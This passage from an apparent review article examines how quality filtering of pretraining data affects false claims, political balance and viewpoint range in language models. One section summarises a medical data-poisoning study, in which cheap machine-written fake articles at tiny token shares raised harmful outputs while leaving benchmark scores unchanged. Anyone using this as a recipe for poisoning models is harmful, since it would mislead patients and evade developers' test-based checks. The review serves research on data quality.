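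| Subject | Pages supporting the answer (average) | Pages refuting it (average) | Refuting pages as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

On textbook facts like these, the raw web is mostly right, so even a perfect truth filter would remove few pages. But Mohri and colleagues call this a very brief study, and they picked subjects with rare keywords so that they could find relevant pages. Few people have a reason to publish falsehoods about astronomy, but more do about vaccines, diets or elections, where the share of false pages could be much higher. The team accepts that false text would do real damage if it looked just like good text but got a fact wrong, for example if a large number of pages gave Copenhagen as the capital of France.

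### What false text does to a model

A model may cope with some kinds of error better than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

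The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. The share would be 50% for a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text. With random errors, it reached 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, although three smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the models learned that rule about as well as the true one. The share was then between 44% and 49% at every size, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

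Krestnikov ran two further experiments to test whether this happens because random errors are hard to predict, while a consistent rule, true or false, is easy to predict. Neither supported that explanation. The model also slightly favored the truth (56% to 44%) over a different kind of consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a solution, so it isn't clear which false rules a model will resist. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 5 points above one half when the errors had no pattern and 7 points below it when the model could learn which error to expect.

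These were small models working on mathematics, with half of all solutions wrong, so the numbers won't carry over to web text. But if the pattern does, scattered slips and typing errors should do less harm than a false claim that thousands of pages repeat in the same form. A filter would mainly need to catch the repeated claims, and quality scores are poor at this because a popular myth can appear in well-written prose.

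*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) added false text to more realistic training data. Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice but sounded like real research, at a cost of less than $100. They then trained seven models on the Pile, each with 1.3 billion parameters, for 31.4 billion tokens. One model was trained on clean text. For the other six, fake articles on general medicine, neurosurgery or medications made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text.

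The researchers read hundreds of passages from the models. The corrupted models gave more harmful information about the targeted subjects and, according to the technology site TechSpot, about medical subjects that the fake articles hadn't covered. When the team replaced only 0.001% of the training text, harmful completions still rose by 4.8%, the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports. According to TechSpot, over 7% of answers at this level contained incorrect information, though a clean model would have made some of those mistakes too. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles of the length the team used.

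This is compatible with the count by Mohri and colleagues, in which the web still looked healthy although 6 to 8% of the relevant pages on some subjects were wrong, because the two percentages have different denominators. If pages about some vaccine make up 0.01% of the training text, false articles amounting to 0.001% of the whole are equal to a tenth of the training text about that vaccine. A small number of false pages can therefore do harm on a subject that few other pages cover.

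The corrupted models did as well as the clean one on standard tests, including five medical ones. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, describes this as unexpected. This is a serious problem for filtering, because developers choose filters by test scores. If one filter let in articles like these and another kept them out, models trained on the two sets of data might still score the same.

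Alber and colleagues put the fake articles directly into the training batches, so they didn't test whether a quality filter would have removed them. A filter that gives high scores to formal, informative prose would probably have kept most of them.

 

The team also sorted the parts of the Pile by how well people check their contents. It classed PubMed, arXiv and Wikipedia as stable, and Common Crawl, StackExchange and OpenWebText as vulnerable because almost anyone can add to them. OpenWebText re-creates WebText, which is part of GPT-3's reference corpus, and its contents are checked only by Reddit users' votes. Part of the text that the filter treats as good is therefore open to misinformation.

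### Two routes to fewer false answers

Filtering could make a model more accurate even if the filter takes no account of truth. Suppose a billion tokens of raw web text contain 40 pages with the correct date of a treaty and 4 with a wrong one. A filter discards 80% of the text, mostly shop listings and spam, but only half of the pages about the treaty. The remaining 200 million tokens contain 20 correct pages and 2 wrong ones, the same ratio as before. But a model trained on a billion tokens of text filtered this way sees the correct date 100 times instead of 40. That may be enough for it to learn the date if 40 would have left it guessing.

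In terms of retention rates, the two effects are

change in the odds of true to false = r_true / r_false

change in correct pages per token = r_true / r_all

where r_true and r_false are the retention rates of pages with the correct and the false claim, and r_all is the share of all text that the filter keeps. In the example, the odds don't change at all, while the number of correct pages per token rises by a factor of 2.5.

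The difference matters for the range of views because removing false claims requires deciding which claims are false, and on a contested question that means taking sides. Removing spam to make room for informative pages requires no such decision, although a filter can still favour one side by accident.

Most of the known benefits of filtering seem to come from more informative text. Filtering improves results on knowledge tests even when the filter's quality scores are a poor guide to what will help. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on versions of C4 and the Pile that had been filtered more or less strictly. The quality classifier ranked academic and biomedical text among the worst, yet filtering helped most on questions about those subjects. Mohri and colleagues found that large models did better without filters if they trained for long enough, which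 makes sense if the main benefit of filtering is to save training time. They cite an experiment on artificial data, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which junk text greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store.

A dataset rated highly for knowledge doesn't always produce a model that does well on knowledge tests. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained identical models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five filtered datasets. FineWeb-Edu had the highest average rating for knowledge, but the model trained on it scored 28% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. The model trained on CuraWeb scored 47%. FineWeb-Edu's developers had found that their filter raised MMLU scores, so part of this gap may come from how soon each model learned to handle the multiple-choice format. The study didn't include a model trained on unfiltered text,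 so it only compares filters with each other.

Exams like MMLU also don't test whether a model will repeat popular myths, only whether it can pick the right answer from a list. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests this with 817 questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. GPT-3, whose web training text had been filtered for quality, did significantly worse than people in almost every category, even with the prompt that helped it most. The comparison is a little unfair, because 437 of the questions were selected using GPT-3 as the target. But it shows that a filtered model can still repeat many popular falsehoods. None of the ten tests in the CuraWeb comparison measures this, so a filter could do well on them without making a model less likely to repeat myths.

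More accurate text doesn't always produce a more accurate model, either. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment on fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from example texts. One set of examples contained only claims supported by reference documents. Another contained claims that passed a check based on the model's own internal signals, and fewer of these were supported by the documents. Yet the model trained on the second set wrote more factual text. Perhaps training a model to state facts it never learned also makes it more likely to make things up. Pretraining may work differently, because models learn most of their facts then.

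### Would selecting for truth change a model's politics?

A developer who wanted to remove false claims could train a classifier on true and false statements, instead of on Wikipedia and random web pages. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) built something similar in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models, which score text and which developers normally use in post-training. They trained base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four sources: TruthfulQA, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, a set of school science questions, and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that language models had written.

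This gave 12 combinations of model size and source. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as a call for police reform and a call to give the police more power. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

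The lean varied considerably by topic. Adding up the coefficients in the team's regression gives the average difference in score between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, in the reward models' arbitrary units. Right-leaning statements scored 0.23 lower on labour unions, 0.07 lower on climate change and 0.01 lower on the minimum wage, but 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation.

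The lean appeared even though Fulay and colleagues removed political content from the true statements before training. They had found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sources. One example was a science question whose answer attributed recent global warming to human actions.

The lean could also come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model might learn to score those words lower. The team trained a much simpler classifier that looks only at sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts that language models had written, so wording may well explain that case. With the other three sources, its results didn't match those of the reward models, so simple differences in wording are an unlikely cause there. However, such a classifier would miss subtler differences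 in tone.

GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, and it may have put the left's case more persuasively. When Fulay and colleagues used a small language model to identify each statement's leaning, it gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements expressed conservative ideas in language more typical of the left. The researchers acknowledge that generated statements can carry such biases, and their experiments can't rule them out.

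The lean could also come from pretraining. Base models are trained on a great deal of web text, and if the reliable-sounding sources in that text tend to lean left on some topics, training a model to reward reliable-sounding statements would also reward left-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues suggest that what models learn about politicised issues in pretraining may play a part. Training the same base models towards a goal other than truth would have helped to test this, but they didn't do so. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, so the cause may have little to do with truth, though the comparison is weaker because those models had different base models and training data.

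Finally, the left-leaning statements might more often be true. That is plausible for climate change, where the parties disagree about something that scientists regard as settled. But many of the statements are about what a government should do, which facts alone can't decide, and nobody labelled the pairs for accuracy. If the left-leaning statements were generally more accurate, the results on the death penalty would also be hard to explain.

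The explanation matters a great deal to developers, because a truth filter that responds to tone or to associations from pretraining would shrink one side's share of the text without making the text more accurate. The reward models with 160 million parameters are closest in size to the classifiers that developers run over web text, and the lean was usually smaller in small models. Researchers could separate the explanations by using pairs of factual claims whose truth is known, with the true claim favouring the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half.

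## Does filtering change the political balance of the training text?

A filter that keeps one side's pages at a lower rate than the other's should shift the political balance of the finished corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the fullest count of political content in such corpora. It covers open models with published training text: Pythia (trained on the Pile), Falcon 2 (RefinedWeb), and Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. The Olmo models are pretrained first on a broad corpus, Dolma, and then more briefly on a more strictly filtered one, Dolmino. Comparing the two corpora is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of filtering.

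### Sorting documents into left, right and neutral

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples, mostly of 200,000 documents per corpus. Two samples of Olmo 2's Dolma gave almost the same result (4.1% left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning in one, 4.3% and 1.6% in the other), so random variation between samples matters little.

A language model then labelled each document left, right or neutral based on its wording, its policy positions and how one-sided it was. It labelled well over nine-tenths of the documents neutral. That label covers both pages with no political content, such as recipes, and political pages with no evident lean, such as centrist editorials.

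To measure the classifier's errors, the team tested it on 4,434 human-labelled articles from 94 of the most visited US news sites. In the study's first version, the classifier was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It correctly identified 66% of the articles on each side and seldom confused the two, labelling 5.6% of right-leaning articles as left and 1.4% of left-leaning articles as right. But it labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right.

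Errors on neutral documents matter most because there are so many of these documents. Suppose 2.5% of the documents in a corpus lean left, 2.5% lean right and 95% are neutral, and the classifier makes mistakes on neutral web pages only a tenth as often as on neutral news. It would still label 1.4 documents left-leaning for every one it labels right-leaning. The revised version combines two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and labels a document left or right if either model does. This finds more of the political documents than either model alone, but it also labels more neutral documents as political.

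| Text | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Left's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 2.55 | 72% |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 2.27 | 69% |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, main stage (Olmo 3) | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 | Pretraining, later stage (Olmo 3) | 1.66 | 62% |
| Two post-training datasets | Post-training (Olmo 3) | 4.5 to 6.3 | 82–86% |

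Ceron and colleagues also checked the lean without the classifier, by counting documents from news outlets whose politics they knew. In three of the pretraining corpora, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86% of the documents from left- or right-leaning outlets. But about 74% of the outlets on their list lean left, so a similar majority would be expected even if the corpora drew equally from every outlet. In the first version of their paper, the team corrected for this, and the left's share fell to 59% in Olmo 2's Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Olmo 2's Dolmino. The lean is probably real, but it may be smaller than the classifier's ratios suggest.

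A left-leaning corpus is, by itself, weak evidence that filtering changed the political balance. If people who write about politics online lean left, or if left-leaning newspapers publish more pages, a filter that ignored politics would still produce a left-leaning corpus.

### Dolma and Dolmino

In the Olmo 3 data, the ratio of left to right is slightly lower in the more strictly filtered corpus (1.66) than in the broader one (1.77). If Dolmino 3 were simply a selection from Dolma 3, the filter would have kept right-leaning documents at about 1.07 times the rate of left-leaning ones. The Olmo 2 data moved the other way. Dolma had 12,790 left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning documents in the sample, a ratio of 2.75, and Dolmino had 10,537 and 3,374, a ratio of 3.12. That corresponds to keeping right-leaning documents at 0.88 times the rate of left-leaning ones. (The Olmo 2 counts come from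 the first version's classifier, so the two generations can't be compared with each other, only within each pair.)

Both changes are small. A filter with a ratio of 0.88 would reduce a view's share from 30% to 27%. One pair moved left and the other right, so stricter curation shows no sign of consistently favouring one side.

Ceron and colleagues go further and suggest that curation does little to change the political content of pretraining text. Their main evidence is a comparison of the corpora on eight policy issues. A language model judged whether each left- or right-leaning document supports or opposes a given policy, and each corpus got a score for each issue:

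stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. The score runs from −1 (every document that takes a side is opposed) to 1 (every one is in support). They then correlated the eight scores between each pair of pretraining corpora. The average correlation was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and even the least similar pair, the Pile and Dolmino 3, reached 0.93.

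The table below shows, for four of the corpora, the percentage of documents that support the policy among those that take a side. The percentages are calculated from the team's counts.

| Policy, and the side that usually supports it | The Pile | RefinedWeb | Dolma (Olmo 2) | Dolmino (Olmo 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection (left) | 77 | 79 | 80 | 83 |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights (left) | 75 | 76 | 79 | 76 |
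| A larger welfare state (left) | 68 | 68 | 77 | 65 |
| Open foreign policy, such as alliances and trade (left) | 59 | 61 | 62 | 65 |
| Restricting migration (right) | 46 | 46 | 41 | 36 |
| Law and order (right) | 42 | 43 | 42 | 31 |
| Free markets and deregulation (right) | 27 | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| Budget cuts and debt reduction (right) | 27 | 29 | 22 | 30 |

The majority is on the same side in all four corpora on every issue, but Dolma and Dolmino differ by 11 percentage points on both law and order and the welfare state. The law and order difference would arise if Dolmino had kept documents in favour at 0.62 times the rate of documents against. That is close to the ratio of 0.6 in the invented case where a filter responds to the view or its style. The equivalent ratio for free markets is 1.32, meaning that supporting documents would have been kept at a higher rate than opposing ones. Dolmino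 is further left than Dolma on four of the issues and further right on the other four, so much of the change cancels out in an overall count of left and right.

The scores for Olmo 2's Dolma and Dolmino have a correlation of 0.95, but this doesn't rule out large changes on individual issues. The correlation depends on whether issues that score high in one corpus also score high in the other, and the eight issues' scores are so far apart that a ten-point shift on a few of them hardly changes it.

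In its own tests, the team also found differences in how strongly the corpora lean. It compared the Pile and RefinedWeb with Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on each issue, and 15 of the 32 comparisons showed a significant difference in strength, including all of those on foreign policy and free markets. None of the comparisons on law and order showed one. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 also didn't differ significantly from each other on that issue, so the large gap in the Olmo 2 data may have more to do with how its developers assembled that dataset than with filtering in general.

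The stance labels are also rough. On 200 hand-labelled documents, the two models tested had average precision of 77% and 78%, so more than a fifth of the labels they assigned were wrong. Precision was lowest on law and order, at 69%. The choice of classifier also reversed one result. The pretraining corpora leaned slightly against an open foreign policy in the first version of the paper, but in favour of one in the revision.

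### What the comparison leaves out

The corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters. Wikipedia, for example, is a noticeable source of left-leaning documents in Olmo 2's Dolmino because its developers chose to include more reference material. To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would have to run several filters on the same raw text and then label the results by political stance. Wettig and colleagues ran several filters on the same text, but they measured subjects and formats.

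Even the least curated of these corpora has been through a good deal of selection. RefinedWeb's developers didn't use a quality classifier, but they did apply the usual earlier steps, such as deduplication. If one of these steps removed more of one side's pages, it would tilt every corpus the same way, and the corpora would still agree closely. Close agreement between filtered corpora is therefore just as compatible with a large shared effect as with no effect. Ceron and colleagues didn't sample the unfiltered web, so they can't tell which occurred.

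Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides counts of pages by website for 96 snapshots of Common Crawl before filtering, along with the addresses that survived in three filtered corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. Dividing the number of surviving pages by the number before filtering would give a retention rate for each news outlet. Comparing these rates across outlets with known leanings would show whether left- or right-leaning ones lose a larger share of their pages. This wouldn't work well for blogs, which supply most of the political documents in the Olmo 2 corpora, because large hosts such as BlogSpot and WordPress carry every kind of opinion under one address.

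A left-right ratio can also stay the same while the sources on each side change. In Olmo 2's Dolma, established news outlets among the 25 largest sources of political documents supplied 11% of all left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In the stricter Dolmino, the corresponding figures were 14% and 1%. Dolma's right-leaning text includes some from traditional conservative publications, such as *National Review* in the US and *The Spectator* in Britain. Dolmino's comes almost entirely from blogs, and its more prominent named sources include Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, which the team describes as fundamentalist Christian resources. Many conservatives would say these do not represent their views. This shift probably narrows the range of views more than the small change in the ratio does, although it is unclear whether the filter or the choice of sources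 caused it.

These counts don't show changes in smaller positions. The café owner's post would probably count as support for free markets, as would an essay in favour of selling off public hospitals. If a filter removed every post like hers and kept the essays, the score for free markets would barely change. The counts also hide changes in positions that fit neither camp, such as support for both open borders and a minimal state, and in centrist views, which are put in the neutral category.

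*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 politically sensitive topics in C4, using a language model to label each text from the perspectives of several invented people. It found that the text leaned strongly progressive on social questions such as gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. The progressive lean on LGBTQ rights exists even though C4's banned-word filter removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people. The filter may still have changed the balance, since the pages it removed may have been more or less progressive than those it kept.

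The result on economics doesn't fit well with the table above, where opponents of free markets outnumber supporters by at least two to one in every corpus. The two studies used different topics, definitions and classifiers, and C4 is a different corpus. Until researchers apply the same method to all the corpora, the economic balance of web text remains uncertain.

### Models and their training text

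Even modest shifts in the political balance of training text deserve attention if that balance shapes a model's answers. Ceron and colleagues gave each model 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They sampled 30 answers for each combination of six wordings and 12 sets of instructions, or 2,160 answers per statement. They then combined the answers into a score for each of the eight issues, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the scores of the model's training text.

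These correlations don't prove that the text caused the models' stances. Each is based on only eight points, and with so few, the usual 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora are also so similar that a model's stances would probably correlate nearly as well with a corpus it had never seen, so the match can't show that a model picked up its stances from its own training text in particular. A shared cause is also possible, because the language models that label the documents learned from similar web text and may share its assumptions about what counts as support.

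A correlation also doesn't show whether a model copies the balance of its text or exaggerates it. If 65% of the documents that take a side favour a policy and a model supports it in 95% of its answers, the correlation can still be perfect, as long as the model exaggerates to the same degree on every issue. In the first version, the base models' stances were weak and inconsistent, while the post-trained versions of Olmo 2 leaned the same way much more firmly. The firmer lean could come from the small amount of political text in post-training, which leans heavily left, or from post-training teaching models to answer questions consistently. The team couldn't separate these explanations.

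### Publishers who shut out crawlers

Filters can only select from what a crawler has collected, and many publishers now disallow crawlers, usually through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore this file, though major AI crawlers generally respect it.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing this was 23% in September 2023.

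For training text, Common Crawl's crawler matters most. Between 40 and 50% of the reputable sites block it, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. This raises the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable news sites in new crawls by a factor of at least 1.6, before any filter runs. A quality filter is unlikely to undo this, because GPT-3's filter barely distinguished reliable from unreliable news. Older crawls still contain much of the reputable sites' earlier material, so the loss mostly affects coverage of recent events.

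The reputable group includes outlets on the centre-left and the centre-right, and the figures above don't show which of them opt out more often. The revised study by Ceron and colleagues found that documents from known news outlets almost disappear from Dolmino 3. Opt-outs could explain this, but so could filtering or the choice of sources.

The clearest effect on viewpoints so far concerns state media, outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They range from editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, to state-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from more than a thousand state media addresses. Among the English pages they found, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

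The team applied 2025 labels to every year, which exaggerates the rise a little. The US agency that runs Voice of America, for example, was labeled independent until 2024 and controlled in 2025. With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

The share of pages from controlled outlets, relative to independent ones, jumped twice. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. From 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less, which Li, Haider and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out. Their figures imply that between the first and last crawls, which are of similar size, independent outlets fell from roughly 470,000 pages to 21,000, while controlled outlets rose from roughly 300,000 to 350,000. FineWeb's filtering can't easily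 explain these changes, because its developers treated old and new crawls in much the same way.

State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl, so they hardly affect the overall balance of a corpus. They could matter on subjects where governments publish a great deal. After removing repeated pages, the team had 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most of the Crimea-related topics the team identified, 95 to 99% of the factual statements from these outlets came from the Russian ones. One Russian outlet wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia in 2014, while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had annexed it. Private newspapers and independent broadcasters also cover Crimea, so training text will still include other accounts, but fewer recent ones if those publishers close their sites. Even a small amount of state media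 may have an effect, since other researchers found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in languages with little web text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual version and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, nearly three-fifths of those state media pages come from state-controlled outlets, which therefore supply about one in ten of all Uyghur pages. A quality filter that favours well-edited news could easily raise that share, because the other text is often of poor quality.

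### Filters that select by viewpoint on purpose

The filters discussed so far change the balance of views as a side effect, but China's rules for training text target some views explicitly. TC260-003, a technical standard for generative AI services issued in 2024, requires developers to inspect each source before collecting from it and to exclude it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The categories include inciting subversion of state power and undermining national unity, as well as violence and obscenity.

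Because the rule applies to whole sources, it can also remove opinions that nobody has banned. If 6% of a discussion forum's posts fall into these categories, a developer has to discard the other 94% as well. The retention rate for a banned view should be close to zero, whereas in the Olmo 2 comparison, the less favoured side's rate on the most affected issue was still about 60% of the other side's.

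The effect on models is hard to isolate because Chinese developers also have to control their models' answers. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compares American and Chinese models using 36,000 English and Chinese prompts on 60 political issues. On US governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted its bias better than the prompt's language did. On China-related issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language mattered more. This may be because American models also learn from Chinese-language text shaped by censorship, but the study measured only the models' answers, so it did not test this explanation.

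In the first version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues suggested a different kind of deliberate filter that would remove heavily politicised text from both left and right. It wouldn't need to favour either side, but it would depend on a classifier like theirs. Their first classifier mistook 32% of left-leaning articles and 28% of right-leaning ones for neutral. If it made the same errors on web text, the remaining political documents would lean slightly further left than before, and a model would have far fewer of them to learn any of the positions from.

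## Does a model lose a view when text expressing it is removed?

The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered for quality, and compare their opinions or the range of claims they make. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Mohri and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered text, but they compared how well the models predicted text, not which opinions they expressed. Ceron and colleagues matched models to the text they were trained on, but those models differ in much more than their filters. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that removed or added text for other reasons, often to make models less toxic.

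### Models that differ only in a filter

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the training text at a time. They trained some models on C4 filtered for quality, with varying strictness, and others on C4 filtered for toxicity. The quality filter was the classifier used to filter training data for PaLM and GLaM, two Google models, and its reference corpus was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The toxicity filter used Perspective API, a tool that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar content.

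The researchers counted how often each model responded with toxic text to prompts designed to elicit it. They also trained each model on labelled examples and tested how well it recognised toxic text. Removing toxic pages from the training data made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, and the strictest filters had the largest effects. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on data from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed.

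Toxicity is not a view, but the two measures correspond roughly to different senses of holding one. The rate of toxic output is part of the spread of a model's answers. Recognition is closer to the ability to state a position well on request, since a model that can't tell when someone is expressing a position probably can't argue for it convincingly. If filtering affects opinions the way it affects toxicity, removing the pages that express an opinion would make a model less likely to voice it and worse at understanding it.

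Later training may not fully repair such a gap. In another experiment, the same team pretrained four models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each one further on examples from the same years as the tests. Scores still fell slightly, by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test.

Quality filtering had a different effect from toxicity filtering. It improved recognition by about 2% and also increased toxic output. This may be because the more toxic documents in these datasets scored higher for quality than the less toxic ones. Books, for example, contain well-edited prose but also profanity and sex. However, removing the highest-quality pages increased toxic output too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Both results would have been hard to predict from what the filter was designed to do, and its effect on opinions may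 be just as hard to predict.

The two kinds of filter also had opposite effects on how well the models answered questions in a range of subjects.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, lenient | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.2 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +0.7 |
| Toxicity, lenient | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, medium | 76% | −2.0 |
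| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −2.7 |

The researchers suggest that toxicity filtering may have lowered scores by leaving less text to learn from. But the medium quality filter raised scores while removing about as much text as the medium toxicity filter, so the type of text removed must matter too. None of these tests involved asking a model for its opinion or counting the positions it could describe.

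Mansour and Heckel (2024) provide a cleaner test of a recent quality filter in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. They trained small models (160 million parameters) on 3.2 billion tokens from each of seven web datasets. The FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models differ only in whether the educational classifier was used to filter their training data. On Paloma, a collection of text that includes tweets, Reddit posts, computer code and academic writing, the FineWeb model had a perplexity of 54.3 and the FineWeb-Edu model had 66.3 (lower is better). On held-out FineWeb-Edu text, the FineWeb-Edu model did better, at 23.7 compared with 28.9.

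Penedo and colleagues had found a similar trade-off, but not every quality filter has this effect. The model trained on DataComp-LM's filtered text had a perplexity of 42.2 on Paloma, the best result from any one of the seven datasets, perhaps because that filter favours Reddit posts and similar discussions. Only a model trained on a mixture of all seven did better, at 41.2. Perplexity reflects the spread of what a model might write in general, not the spread of its answers to a question. A model could do badly on tweets because of their hashtags and slang and still present both sides of an argument fairly.

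Base models seem to reproduce the character of their filtered text quite closely. Mansour and Heckel had three larger base models, one trained on each of RefinedWeb, DataComp-LM's text and FineWeb-Edu, write thousands of passages starting from a single token. A classifier trained to tell the three datasets apart identified which model wrote a passage 89.2% of the time, almost as often as it identified the source of real web pages (89.8%). Some of the clues were superficial, such as the frequent line breaks in DataComp-LM's text. But when they tested a model trained on four very different sources, including books, Wikipedia and computer code, it produced each kind of text in roughly the same proportion as in its training data. Nobody has checked whether the same applies to opinions. If it does, a filter that reduces a view's share of the pages would reduce how often a base model expresses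 it.

### Whether other text carries the same content

Removing a source doesn't necessarily remove what a model would have learned from it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, researchers trained nine models on the Pile, leaving out a different group of sources each time. Leaving out academic papers, about 13% of the text, raised the model's score on academic questions by 2.2%, while leaving out web pages from Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. The researchers suspect that web pages and books cover most of the academic material needed for these questions. But leaving out PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, even though the rest of the Pile includes plenty of health pages.

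Common Crawl is also the largest source, so some of the damage may come from losing so much text. Each omission was tested with only one model, so differences of a point or two are unreliable. Still, the results fit the idea that when a filter removes the café owner's page, a model can learn her argument from other pages, unless few others make it.

A view can also survive in a few sentences of a page about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving nearby knowledge such as biology. They found that models can learn from short stretches of text within a document, so a filter that works on whole documents would have to discard a lot of harmless text to remove everything relevant. Quality filters also keep or discard whole documents. A newspaper article that quotes an unpopular opinion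 in order to criticise it may pass the filter, and the model can then learn the opinion from the quotation, though only the parts the critic chose to quote.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the deliberate removal of a subject by comparing models trained with and without documents on hazardous biology. Its strict filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from the final part. The paper presents such filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering, unlike safeguards that further training can easily remove. If this applied to opinions, it would be hard to get a model to make an argument it had never learned. But that filter targeted one subject, while a quality filter removes a view only as a side effect and would rarely remove every page expressing it.

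*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the closest test involving attitudes, which examines whether writing about AI in the training text affects how models behave. The researchers added synthetic documents that portray AI positively, and for some models they also removed existing discussion of AI. The removal produced only a marginal further improvement on tests of misbehaviour, both in base models and after post-training, and made little difference to scores on a standard personality questionnaire. So removing a body of text may hardly change a model's default answers when other documents push it strongly in one direction. The comparison is weaker evidence about removal on its own, because all the models in it had seen the added documents.

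### Unwanted text can make a model easier to correct

Developers usually assume that less toxic training text produces a less toxic assistant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, to a fixed amount of text from C4. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each mixture. On each mixture, they trained two copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different random starting points.

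As expected, base models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic, but they were also better at recognising toxicity, which agrees with the results from removing toxic text. The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' responses to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Later treatment | Clean text only | 10% 4chan text |
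|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference judgments | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

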